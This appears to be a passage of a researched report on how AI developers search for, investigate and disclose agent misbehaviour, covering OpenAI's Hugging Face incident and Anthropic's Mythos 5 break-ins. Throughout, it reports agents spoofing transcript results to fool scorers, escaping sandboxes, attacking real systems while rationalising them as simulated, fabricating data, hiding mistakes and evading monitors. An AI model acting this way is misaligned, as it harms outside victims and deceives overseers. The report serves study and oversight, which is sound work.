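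The fuller set changed the findings as well as the totals. The investigators learned that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts only once they had this set.

### Which records a developer needs to keep

Investigators can search only the records that survive, and even the records of a current investigation can be incomplete. Most of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied lacked a small part of the agent's activity. One reason was that the containers, the isolated software environments in which the agents worked, sometimes reset to an earlier state. A reset erased the latest part of the transcript and the agent's memory of it, but any messages the agent had posted stayed on the board. Two of the 100 traced messages came from an agent whose record of sending them had been erased by a reset. The agent later found the messages and noted that it did not remember writing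 them. The investigators estimate that resets erased 3–4% of the activity of agents that had found the board.

The transcripts also gave only approximate start and end times, with no time for each action. To put events in order, the investigators searched for moments when an agent saw the real time, for example by checking its computer's date, and estimated the times in between. When they tested this method on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds and the largest was about nine hours. A developer could avoid this work by storing the time of every action.

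To search for incidents, a developer needs complete transcripts, including the chain of thought and the result of every command. It also needs an inventory listing each run's model version, test environment and actual network settings, which reviewers use to decide what to search. Logs from the network and from shared servers should be stored where the agents cannot reach them. Staff should copy a compromised server before they repair it. When OpenAI rebuilt its package server on 6 July, it erased the earlier message board, and the investigators saw only one transcript from before that date.

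The timing of the copy matters too. OpenAI copied the later board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator control of the cluster that ran it and could have edited or deleted messages. Wijk and colleagues think the agents are unlikely to have changed much, because their known attempts at deletion had failed, but could not rule it out.

### When the transcript is false

At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%, contain false results that agents inserted to fool the program they thought would score their work. The agents already had a way to calculate the secret answers to their hacking exercises, but they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had not obtained as intended. So they looked for a way to make it appear that they had solved the exercises properly. In fact, OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had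 got its answer.

Wijk and colleagues call this technique spoofing. When a model issues a command, a small program in its working environment runs it and returns the result, and the transcript stores both the command and the result. On 9 July an agent broke out of its container and found a way to add false text in front of a real result. By 11 July other agents could suppress the real result, and then replace the program that handled commands with a fake one. In one test, the transcript shows a command to print "REAL" and then pause, but that command never ran. The stored result is "SPOOFTEST", and it came back without a pause.

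All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious experiments like this one, and the transcript does show the actions that set up the deception. But once the impostor was in place, an agent could display one command and run another, and a reader would see only the false one. Agents also edited activity logs inside their containers. In a short summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) points out that the transcripts did not come from these logs, that the agents realised this, and that the investigators saw no agent succeed in rewriting the real record during the period they studied.

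The 7% figure is a minimum. An earlier sweep for deception had missed the spoofing entirely. The investigators discovered it in follow-up work and wrote a new sweep for tampering, but that also missed some known cases, including the agent that had founded the message board. More skilful tampering would be even harder to detect from the transcript alone. To address this, reviewers can compare the transcript with a record made outside the agent's machine. If the transcript shows a harmless command but the network log shows a large upload, a reviewer knows to distrust the transcript.

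In one sweep, the investigators looked for agents planning to manipulate their written reasoning to fool the scorer, and found no evidence of it. In this incident, the reasoning was therefore often a better guide than the command results. Reviewers cannot count on that next time, since an agent that expected people to read its reasoning might write it differently.

### AI models as readers

Many of the Hugging Face transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Over six days on OpenAI's premises, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading for the three investigators. In a typical sweep, Sol read each transcript in sections and listed the entries that showed a particular behaviour, with an explanation and an importance score from one to five. Another agent read the highest-scoring entries and a random selection of the rest, then wrote a report. The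 investigators ran twelve such sweeps over the full set.

They estimate that the investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. That is roughly $300 for each of the 1,300 transcripts, though it includes repeated sweeps and much other analysis. At the same rate, reviewing the 9.2 million transcripts in Anthropic's second stage would have cost about $2.8 billion. Anthropic's transcripts were presumably much shorter on average, and it asked a narrower question. Even so, the comparison suggests that no developer can give millions of transcripts the attention that these 1,300 received.

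Even with more computing power, the investigators were short of time. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators did not manage to read much of the output from several sweeps, including the full-scale sweep for evasion of security checks. The quality of what they did read varied. A sweep for agents that had considered warning a human returned ten hits, of which only three to six were genuine. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Checking this work by hand was slow because the board messages were hard to understand without a lot of context.

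Wijk and colleagues also found that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one run, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project, labelled to look like a routine diagnostic test. Sol's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the submission, even though those agents were attackers too.

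Sol itself accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, and an unreleased OpenAI model for nearly all the rest. The investigators did not catch Sol lying in its analysis, but they say they might not have noticed if it had. They raise the possibility that reading transcripts of agents helping one another could make a model more inclined to protect those agents, though there is no direct evidence that this happened. The lenient readings, however, are documented, and they are enough to distort a review even if the model does not intend to deceive.

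Anthropic's search had a similar weakness, since Claude reviewed the transcripts of other Claude models. Anthropic says that it could not check every output of its AI graders by hand, and that it trusts comparisons between two sets of results more than any single rate. This is reasonable for an experiment, where a grader that is equally lenient in both conditions may still reveal the difference between them. Comparison does not solve the problem in a search, because a lenient reviewer leaves incidents out.

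### Making the readers more reliable

Wijk and colleagues got somewhat better results by adjusting the instructions they gave the reader, but they think a competent human with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. It also helps to have the reader judge some transcripts with the chain of thought removed, because one of Anthropic's monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident after accepting the model's written claim that everything was simulated.

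A model from another developer would at least not be judging transcripts from its own model family. If two models each catch 80% of incidents and their misses are independent, together they catch 96%. If they miss the same incidents, the second adds nothing, and models from different companies may well miss some of the same ones. The two models' false alarms also add up. The most useful transcripts for people to read are therefore probably those on which the models disagree.

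Transcripts contain trade secrets, so a developer will hesitate to send them to a competitor's servers. It could instead run a model with public weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) on its own machines. Safety filters can also interfere with the search. OpenAI's cybersecurity filters interrupted the investigators' work with Sol until the company switched them off, and Hugging Face had the same trouble with Anthropic's. A developer using a rival's model for this work may need the rival to grant an exception in advance.

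People should spot-check the transcripts that AI readers rejected as well as those they flagged, because missed incidents can only be found among the rejected ones. Checking flagged transcripts only reveals false alarms. A random sample of rejected transcripts is unlikely to include a rare incident, for the reasons given above, but people can concentrate on the riskiest groups, such as long hacking runs in which the model never solved its task. They can also judge whether an AI reader's explanations are fair, which may show that it is too lenient before anyone finds a missed incident.

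The most direct test of the search is to plant known cases. Staff put transcripts of bad behaviour into the collection without telling the readers which they are, then count how many the search finds. If it finds all of them, 29 planted cases are enough to show with 95% confidence that it would catch at least 90% of cases of that kind. At the same confidence, showing a catch rate of at least 95% takes 59 cases, and 99% takes 299. Anthropic already has suitable material from its simulation of the Mythos 5 exercise, in which about 123 of 150 runs included severely harmful actions. Staff would have to remove anything that marks these as simulations, and should add other kinds of misconduct, such as misuse of an internal network or falsified command results.

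Staff have to add planted cases before the first filter. If they add them only to the 9.2 million transcripts that reach the AI reader, they learn nothing about the 472 million that the filter discarded. No planted case would have exposed the July failure, because staff would have planted the case among the 141,006 runs they had already decided to search. To catch that kind of error, someone has to compare the list of runs searched with a list from another source, such as the partner's records of every test it hosted.

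## Establishing why a model misbehaved

The right repair after an incident depends on why the model misbehaved. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a website for AI safety research), gives the example of a company that catches its model deleting the code that monitors it. If the model was confused and deleted the code to make a program run faster, a simple filter that holds back destructive commands until a person approves them would be enough. But if the model meant to disable the monitoring, it would find a way round the filter, and the company would need stronger and more expensive protection.

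The post calls this kind of investigation model forensics. It uses "misalignment" only for cases in which a model knows that it is violating the user's intent and acts anyway. If the model causes harm without realising it, the post calls that a mistake. A bad action alone could be either, and the post lists ten alarming cases that turned out to have more innocent explanations. In one, models solving maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, which looked like self-preservation. Researchers found that the models were unsure whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. The behaviour disappeared when the instructions specified that the shutdown took priority.

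Anthropic's assessment of 9 September 2026 applied such methods to real break-ins and overturned the explanation the company had given six weeks earlier.

### The July explanation

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the software that runs a test.) By its account, the models had been falsely told that they had no internet access, and they arguably had reason to conclude that their targets were simulated. Hacking exercises often include realistic details, so realism was not clear evidence that a target was real. Mythos 5's chain of thought seemed to confirm this explanation, since the model kept calling the internet a simulation.

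Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, kept attacking a company after identifying it as real, while the newest, an internal research model, stopped once it identified its target as real. Anthropic said this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned that three isolated incidents could not establish a trend.

Both conclusions relied on what each model wrote and did in the original run. For the September assessment, Anthropic also changed the conditions to see whether the behaviour changed.

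### Reading the chain of thought

Mythos 5's run contains nearly 1,900 actions, each preceded by a passage of reasoning. Anthropic found three passages, about 1%, in which the model clearly treated new evidence as a sign that it was on the real internet. In another 72%, it described the evidence as part of the simulation, and in the remaining 27% it did not address the matter.

Some of the model's behavior fits poorly with a sincere belief that everything was simulated. In five passages, it responded to a sign that its environment was real by noting that its next step would work whether or not it was. It never systematically tested whether the internet was real, and it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which is an unlikely part of a hacking exercise. The five passages are weaker evidence than they seem, because the model wrote none of them while considering a harmful action.

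Reading the chain of thought can establish which reasons a model gave and when, but not whether those reasons produced the action. An experiment in *Why did my model do that?*, an earlier post by the forensics researchers, shows how much a model's stated reasons can differ from the causes of its action. The researchers asked Kimi K2.5, an openly available Chinese model, to improve a fundraising email. The company's files showed that its main client was using its product to monitor and target an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In 65% of runs the model exposed this, typically by adding a warning to the email.

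Kimi gave several reasons at once, including ethics, the law and investors' interests. Removing the ethical content from the files cut the rate to 35%, a drop about three times as large as any other single change produced, even though ethics was not the reason Kimi cited most often. The rate approached zero only when the researchers removed several factors together. It also depended heavily on who would receive the email, at 88% for the company's board, 29% for a reporter and 11% for landlords. If Kimi had acted purely on ethical grounds, the rate would presumably have varied less between recipients.

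Anthropic says it still trusts the chain of thought and the model's answers to questions more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That trust is hard to reconcile with the company's experience in July, when the chain of thought led it to the wrong explanation. The chain of thought is more useful for generating hypotheses than for testing them.

### Questioning the model

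To question a model about an incident, investigators cut the transcript at a chosen point, insert a message as if a human had interrupted the run, and record the model's answer. They can repeat this hundreds of times at different points.

Anthropic asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Just after the model committed to publishing its malicious package, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of answers. The share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero by the time the model published the package, around action 1,400. Over the same period, the model gathered more evidence that the systems were real, which should have made it acknowledge the possibility more often.

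Late in the run, the rate jumped back to about 40% after a compaction, in which software replaces the older part of a long transcript with a summary. This suggests that the model's stated certainty depended partly on the accumulated text of its earlier reasoning.

The answers also varied with details that should not have mattered. When Anthropic described the question as a private note that the test's operators would not read, the share of answers that acknowledged possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. When the model admitted some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it withdrew the admission and claimed to be certain that everything was simulated, and in only 7% did it stop or limit its actions. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called that figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% or less.

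These contradictions show that at least some of the answers were not accurate reports of a belief, but not which ones. A question's wording affects the reply, and the question itself can raise a doubt that played no part in the original run. The 88% therefore does not prove that the model was thinking about real victims when it chose its plan, though it does show that the model could easily have done so.

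### Showing the evidence to a fresh copy

Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the result of each command from the run, one at a time and without the earlier transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results likely to have come from real systems. The model had described 72% as simulated during the original run, so it must have called at least about half of them simulated then and probably real in isolation.

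The comparison is weak because the model in the incident had read an instruction saying that it had no internet access, and the fresh copies had not. Even an unbiased reader who trusted that instruction would have needed stronger evidence to conclude that a website was real. The result shows that Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, but it cannot separate the effect of biased reasoning from that of the false instruction.

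The internal research model showed a smaller gap. Fresh copies judged 66% of its evidence to be real, compared with 31% in its own reasoning. This comparison covers only the period when the model was openly debating the matter, so the two models' figures are not directly comparable. When Anthropic later confronted the research model with the charge of bias, the model accepted at least part of the charge every time.

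### Changing the evidence and running the model again

Resampling is a more direct test of the July explanation. Investigators restart the model from a chosen point in the transcript, change the evidence it sees and check whether it acts differently. If Mythos 5 had attacked because it sincerely thought the internet was simulated, it should have attacked less often when the edited evidence made that harder to believe.

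Anthropic restarted the run at action 58, when the model was still exploring, and at action 67, when it was about to commit to publishing the package. Anthropic altered the previous output to include signs of a real or a fake system, such as different security certificates, and let the model continue for five turns. At action 67, signs of a real system raised the share of runs in which the model said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But the model acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of runs whichever evidence it saw. At action 58, it did so in roughly 74% to 89% of runs, and the evidence again had no clear effect. In one continuation, the model wrote that it was looking at either the real package registry or a very complete simulation, and was "proceeding regardless".

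Anthropic bases its new conclusion on resampling, interpretability and a closer reading of the chain of thought, and is less certain of the first two than of the third. Still, this experiment counts against the July explanation, because the model's statements about its surroundings changed a great deal while its actions hardly changed. The false instruction stayed in the transcript throughout, so it cannot explain the result in the way it might for the fresh copies.

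Anthropic had more success with a blunter edit, which stated that the host was live on the public internet and was not an emulation. With that line added, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. So the model's beliefs did affect its actions, but it stopped only when it was nearly certain that it was attacking real systems. Continuing when this was a serious possibility can reasonably be called reckless.

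Anthropic suspected that the model carried on partly because it had already started. To test this, Anthropic inserted a reminder to stay within the systems named in the task. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when one turn of its own activity came after the reminder, and in 40% when three turns did.

In July, Anthropic thought that clear instructions about scope would probably have kept its models from going online at all. The reminder experiment makes this less certain for Mythos 5, whose run lasted hundreds of times as many turns as the test. But the model had already begun to misbehave when it saw the reminder, so an instruction at the very start might still have kept it from choosing the plan.

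Resampling also has limits. The model inherits everything it did before the restart, so some of its later misconduct may be a continuation of what came earlier. Investigators also can't restore the live internet as it was on the day of the original run. For reruns of several turns, another Claude model simulated the results of Mythos 5's commands, and an AI grader then judged Mythos 5's actions.

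### The model that stopped

Resampling also undermined July's most encouraging finding, that the internal research model stopped attacking an outside company after recognising its name. The model had lost its original target when the test automatically shut down the machine after 24 hours. It used about 50,000 tokens working out whether the internet it had found was real, concluded that it was a complete replica, and then attacked the company. When Anthropic restarted the model from the point where it recognised the name and let it take up to ten more actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of reruns.

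The original run may still have been likely to end well eventually. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, it would have had an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. But if a model that ignores the evidence once tends to keep ignoring it, the model might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth. Either way, a single good outcome was poor evidence that newer models behave better.

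Replacing the company's name with a fictitious one reduced the rate of backing off to zero. Anthropic also wrote the first words of the model's reasoning for it. The model always backed off when its reasoning began by stating that the target was real, and never did when it began by stating that the internet was simulated.

Part of the July explanation still holds in this case. Anthropic changed the instructions so that the model could end the task without penalty if a fault had made it impossible. The model ended the task within four turns in every rerun that started near the point where it found that its target was gone. It did so within ten turns in only 40% of reruns that started after it had finished debating whether the internet was real. An operational fix that gave the model a working way to end the task would probably have prevented this break-in.

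When questioned during the attack, Opus 4.7 said in 89% of answers that the company was real and in 75% that it had authorisation. When Anthropic asked who had granted the authorisation, the model always conceded that its actions were not permitted. In reruns under the original conditions, it engaged the real system about 69% of the time. Showing it a record that the company had existed for years left the rate almost unchanged, at 67%. A banner on the company's system forbidding access reduced the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read from the system. A direct note from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

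The Opus 4.7 result also shows that editing a transcript can change behaviour when the edit addresses the right cause, so a fault in the technique is less likely to explain why moderate evidence failed to change Mythos 5's behaviour. The early checkpoint of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has studied only briefly, never described its surroundings as a simulation. It treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise, so a model can carry out this kind of break-in without believing it is in a simulation.

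### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes. These might reveal doubts that don't appear in the model's written output. Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into a descriptive paragraph, and the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word.

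The template lens found traces of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in text where Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated, against 8.2% in comparable passages. For 44 of the 234 actions in which the model called its environment simulated, the autoencoder's descriptions contained a signal that the environment was real. For 4% of the model's reassuring answers, the descriptions repeatedly characterised the model as rationalising.

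None of this evidence is strong. The autoencoder can produce false descriptions. Anthropic also offers an innocent reading, that a model writing out an argument for carrying on is literally "building a justification for continuing", whether or not it is sincere. The company ran a helpful comparison on the internal research model. It found signs of rationalisation in 10 of 210 answers in which the model carried on, which is a small number, and no reliable sign in answers in which the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. The case against Mythos 5 would be nearly as strong without these tools.

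### Rebuilding the scenario

All of these methods start from a few transcripts. Anthropic also built simulated versions of the incidents to find out how readily its models would misbehave in similar ways without starting from those transcripts. In the main simulation, another AI model plays the environment and tries to draw out misbehaviour during a hacking exercise that can be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. A second group of tests gives the model ordinary programming and data work that it can finish only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox.

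| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action, hacking exercise | Runs with an attempted escape, sandbox tests |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic emphasises that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 do far better than Mythos 5. But in the hacking exercise they do no better than Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7, both of which broke into real systems, and they do worse than Sonnet 5. With 150 runs, a rate near 30% has a margin of error of about seven points, so small differences between models mean little. The sandbox tests are better evidence that newer models have improved.

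The absolute rates require even more caution. "Severely harmful" covers faking an identity or deceiving a person as well as breaking into a system, so the 82% figure does not measure break-ins alone. The simulation is designed to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic does not know how often an impossible task with unclear permissions arises in practice. The rebuilt exercise also states a scope, which the original tests' instructions never did.

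A deeper problem with the replication is that its environment really was simulated. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had written that at least some of what it was dealing with was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted the infrastructure as real but took the people or companies for bots or actors. A model that does harm only after correctly spotting a simulation might be safe in the real world, but in the original incident Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that it was in one. The replication shows that the model is willing to take severely harmful actions, but not how often this would lead to real damage.

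Anthropic also built a simplified version of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, with a message board where other agents had left instructions. None of the eight models in the table attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs.

### Looking for the cause in training

The cheating version of Opus 4.8 points to reward hacking as a possible cause. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task by exploiting a flaw in its grading. A model rewarded for this during training might learn to cross other boundaries too. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking explains most of the difference between its models in the sandbox tests, but has not confirmed this.

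The company had classifiers label training episodes to find where the biased reasoning came from. Between about 2% and 4% of episodes contained mild forms, in which a model recognised a rule and then found reasons not to follow it. The most common excuse was that the tests would not check for violations. The mild forms did not become more frequent as training went on, which they should have done if training had been rewarding them. They also did not consistently predict which models would show the severe form.

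A narrower pattern looks more like the incident. In some computer-use tasks, faults in the environment blocked the intended solution, and the model guessed passwords, bypassed logins or made up data, reasoning that the website was a mock-up. In one case Mythos 5 paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway. The website was a mock-up, and Anthropic thinks that training so much in simulations may have made its models inclined to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. Early in Mythos 5's training this behaviour was far more common than in the other models Anthropic checked, but by the end its rate in the affected kinds of task had fallen from about 0.65% of episodes to 0.14%.

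Anthropic found no single root cause, but it now regrets releasing a version of Mythos 5 trained without some early environments for teaching a model to respect boundaries. In such an environment, the task might be impossible, and the model would earn a reward only for accepting failure. Anthropic had also trained a version with these environments, and had weak evidence that they made the model lazier. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but staff found it much more usable.

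To test the effect, Anthropic took a checkpoint from midway through Mythos 5's training and continued training it with a wider range of these environments. It then scored the models on 12 scenarios, with five runs each, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. The midway checkpoint averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 about 4.1, and the version with the additional environments about 2.8. This is good evidence that the extra training reduces biased reasoning, but it does not show where the habit came from. Leaving out the additional environments cannot have created the habit, because the released version also improved on the midway checkpoint.

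### Which monitors would have caught the incidents

Anthropic replayed the first three incidents through several of its monitors. The results are relevant to the cause of the incidents as well as to prevention, because a monitor that reads the model's reasoning can accept the same bad justifications the model did.

One offline monitor, which reviews transcripts after the fact, flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during the attack but only about 1% of Mythos 5's. When Anthropic removed Mythos 5's chain of thought and left only the commands, their results and any user messages, the monitor flagged about 50%. By contrast, it flagged the internal research model's incident only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it, and it flagged nothing when given the actions alone. A developer therefore needs to run such a monitor both with and without the reasoning.

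The system that blocks dangerous actions in Anthropic's programming product would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. The system is instructed to allow normal hacking exercises, and the internal model's run looked unusually like one. After a denial, Mythos 5 often tried a similar action again, while Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company.

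The filters that stop customers from using Claude for hacking would have ended every session almost immediately, because the instructions describe an attack. Even with the instructions hidden, the filters flagged more than 40% of turns. Both results are reassuring about ordinary use. Tests of hacking ability run without such filters, so Anthropic relies on new monitors that halt a run when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet. Anthropic says these monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents, but it built them after the incidents, so the old transcripts are an easy test.

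### Forensics on a lazy model

*Model Incrimination*, the research paper behind the Alignment Forum post, tries a similar approach on six artificial tasks. Investigators first read the chain of thought for possible explanations, then change the environment to see which explanation predicts the model's behaviour. They can't check the true motive directly, so the paper's standard of evidence is agreement between independent experiments.

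The post outlines one experiment on Kimi K2 Thinking, a relative of the model in the fundraising test. The researchers told it to add an automatic check to a software project and save the result. The project already contained many errors, and the check blocked the save until someone fixed them. In 13% of runs the model broke its instructions and used a workaround. Its reasoning included remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

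If laziness was the cause, the model should have used fewer workarounds when there were fewer errors to fix, and the researchers found that it did. If the model had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes have advised against fixing the errors when asked about the situation as an outsider, but it never did. The researchers concluded that the model preferred less effort.

The researchers found it harder to establish whether the model knew that the user would disapprove. They let it choose how widely a reviewer would check its work, expecting a model that knew this to pick the narrow option, which would miss the workaround. The model picked that option no more often after cheating than after honest work. That counts against deliberate deception, but the model might have recognised the test, misunderstood the choice or been unwilling to go as far as a cover-up. The researchers report no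 substantial evidence of misalignment and add that they could easily be wrong.

Mythos 5's behaviour is hard to classify as either misalignment or a mistake. Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading, so it may not have "known" that it was doing wrong. But it is hard to call an error innocent when the model interprets the same evidence correctly in isolation and carries on when the evidence improves. The post on forensics also quotes the researcher Jack Lindsey, who doubts whether models have motives in the human sense, since one part of a model may drive an action while another represents disapproval of it. The post therefore treats a motive as any simple factor that helps to explain behaviour across many situations. By that standard, "keeps going unless certain that the harm is real" is a reasonable account of Mythos 5, regardless of what it believed.

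### Who chooses the explanation

A developer has an interest in attributing a model's misbehavior to a configuration error, because resealing a sandbox costs less than retraining a model and a configuration error is less embarrassing than a reckless product. Anthropic's July report shows how easily a developer can favor this explanation without being dishonest. The company had the full Mythos 5 transcript and noticed that the model had gone to lengths that would have alerted a human participant, but it still settled on the explanation more favorable to its model.

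Reviewers can also differ on whether to call the same motive "innocent" or "misaligned". The forensics post counts aggressive behaviour by Mythos Preview among its ten innocent cases because the model was overzealous in pursuing the user's goals. Anthropic's September assessment attributes reckless acts by the same model to the same motive, but cites them as an earlier example of misalignment.

Independent researchers can also favour innocent explanations. Readers of *Why did my model do that?* challenged its suggestion that o3, an OpenAI model, had deliberately underperformed on a test because it was confused about what the user wanted. One commenter pointed out that removing the behaviour completely took a lot of explicit counter-instruction. One of the researchers replied that the confusion explanation fitted the evidence so far but was "far from conclusive", and regretted the wording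 of the post's conclusion.

Reviewers also risk reading too much guilt into a transcript. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many misalignment studies that describe models in human terms need stronger evidence before they can support critical safety decisions. An outside critic could quote only Mythos 5's most damning sentences, just as a developer could quote only the model's claims about a simulation.

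The best reply to both worries is that other people can repeat an edited rerun. Someone who doubts that Mythos 5 ignored moderate evidence can restart it at action 67, change the certificates and count how often it still uses its original route, which is a much firmer basis for argument than two readings of the same paragraph. A critic with access to the model can also expose selective reporting by trying edits of intermediate strength. If Anthropic had published only the blunt edit, after which the model never used its original route, Mythos 5 would have looked confused but well-behaved, while the milder edits alone would have made it look indifferent to everything.

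Few people currently have that access. Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can check Anthropic's reading of the chain of thought or show the evidence to a different model. But repeating the reruns requires Mythos 5 with its hacking filters removed, because they would stop the session during the opening instructions. The internal research model has never been public. METR, which is investigating all four incidents under an agreement with Anthropic, is better placed than the public to repeat the experiments.

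A rerun also needs more than the transcript. The forensics post recommends keeping snapshots of the files the model was working on, but says these may not be enough if the model used live outside services. Two teams may then simulate those services' replies differently and get different results. They should publish the simulated replies along with the counts, so that readers can see whether the model or its environment caused the difference.

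## Ranking incidents, fixing causes and publishing results

A search usually turns up far more cases than a developer can investigate in depth. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of cases. According to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026), Axios's sources said that most of the results were unpublished and had caused no known tangible harm.

A total like that is hard to interpret on its own. Laboratories carry out hundreds of thousands of runs, according to Asianet Newsable, and even a 2% rate would produce 10,000 cases in 500,000 runs. Some cases may be only flags from an automated monitor. OpenAI tells customers in *Misalignment monitoring* that a flag means someone should review what the agent did, and does not establish that the agent went against its instructions.

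The total also depends on whether a developer counts incidents, runs or individual actions. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute ran one hacking evaluation 122 times. In 10 of those runs agents acted against real targets on the internet, and the institute listed 19 such actions, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*. The institute declared one incident. A developer in the same position could truthfully report any of these three figures.

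Many cases come from tests that developers design to provoke misbehaviour. The number of these cases depends largely on how often developers run the tests, because ten times as many runs of the same model will produce about ten times as many cases. The count is therefore meaningful only alongside the number of runs, and developers should report it separately from cases that arose in ordinary work. They still have to investigate provoked cases, because an agent can reach a real system during a test.

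### What to investigate first

The AI Security Institute judged each of the 19 actions by the harm it could have caused. The worst by that measure was an attempt to put malicious code into a public software project, which failed only because a person rejected the code. A ranking by actual harm would have put this attempt near the bottom.

The developer should still choose whom to contact first based on actual harm to outsiders. A company whose password has leaked needs to change it that day, even if no one knows why the model took it. OpenAI followed roughly this order in its own review, according to its notice, quoted by thezvi in *What Also Happened*. It began by notifying outsiders whose security controls its models may have bypassed, whose services they may have disrupted, or whose websites they had otherwise harmed.

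New kinds of behaviour deserve attention even when they do no damage, because they may show that a published test result no longer holds. Diario TI's *OpenAI crea un marco para informar conductas desalineadas de sus modelos* reports that OpenAI's criteria for disclosure include behaviour that contradicts its published safety evaluations, coordination between models, and attempts to evade oversight.

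Reviewers need to take more care when ranking repeated incidents. Five thousand copies of one escape attempt, all from the same faulty test, probably share a cause, so reviewers can study a few closely and count the rest. If they scored every case and added up the scores, that fault would outrank a single break-in. However, a behaviour that returns after a repair should move up the list, because the repair has probably failed.

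### OpenAI's disclosure process

OpenAI's process followed an incident that the company had not disclosed. Its agents had taken over a German-language wiki, posed as moderators and used the site to swap tips on cheating in tests (The Indian Express, *OpenAI agents target obscure sites, Anthropic reveals 4th hacking incident*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed this in early September and said that the field had no clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that OpenAI had signed a European code with reporting deadlines, but that a wiki full of agents' posts fits none of the code's categories cleanly.

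On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The company conceded that its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI had often waited to report several cases together or put them in the system card for a new model.

Any employee can now flag a case. The safety and alignment teams work out what happened, what they still don't know and whether it affected anyone outside the company, then decide whether to publish. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

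- **Ready for disclosure:** OpenAI aims to publish within six business days.
- **Minor investigation:** OpenAI aims to publish within twelve business days.
- **Larger investigation:** there is no fixed deadline.

Staff can take a disagreement to OpenAI's safety advisory group and then to the company's leadership. When a case involves outsiders, OpenAI's legal duties and its duty to notify them take priority over publication.

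The best feature of the process is that OpenAI can report an incident before it knows the cause. A developer that can publish the facts alone has less reason to add an untested explanation like the one Anthropic gave in July.

The main weakness is that larger investigations have no deadline. OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have been handled as one, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), so the deadlines cover simpler cases but not the most serious ones. Some delay can be justified, since a victim may need time to fix a vulnerability before attackers read about it. But OpenAI could still announce within twelve days that a larger investigation exists, when the event happened and roughly what kind of harm it involved.

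OpenAI also controls every step. The published reports don't include every case it knows about, as Diario TI notes, so outsiders can't tell what the company chose to leave out.

### The six cases published with it

Two of the six cases involve the summaries that a model writes for itself when a long run exceeds the amount of text it can read at once. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* reports that an unreleased model from the Astra family put stray instructions into 27 summaries, including one telling its next instance to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI called this extremely rare and saw no obvious way that training had rewarded it.

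During training, GPT-5.6 Sol used its summaries to hide mistakes. One agent that could not find some historical data proposed inventing plausible values and telling the user only if asked.

In the third case, an internal model was looking for a company's earnings figures. It searched public code for exposed access keys and found one that worked, but the key did not give it the figures. The model then made up figures and claimed they came from the source the user had requested.

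The fourth report covers two cases in which a model uploaded a file without first asking the user. One model already had the answer to a question about the sizes of lakes, but the user wanted a source, so the model put its own file on a public website to cite as the source. Another model uploaded a photograph from its task to use an outside image search.

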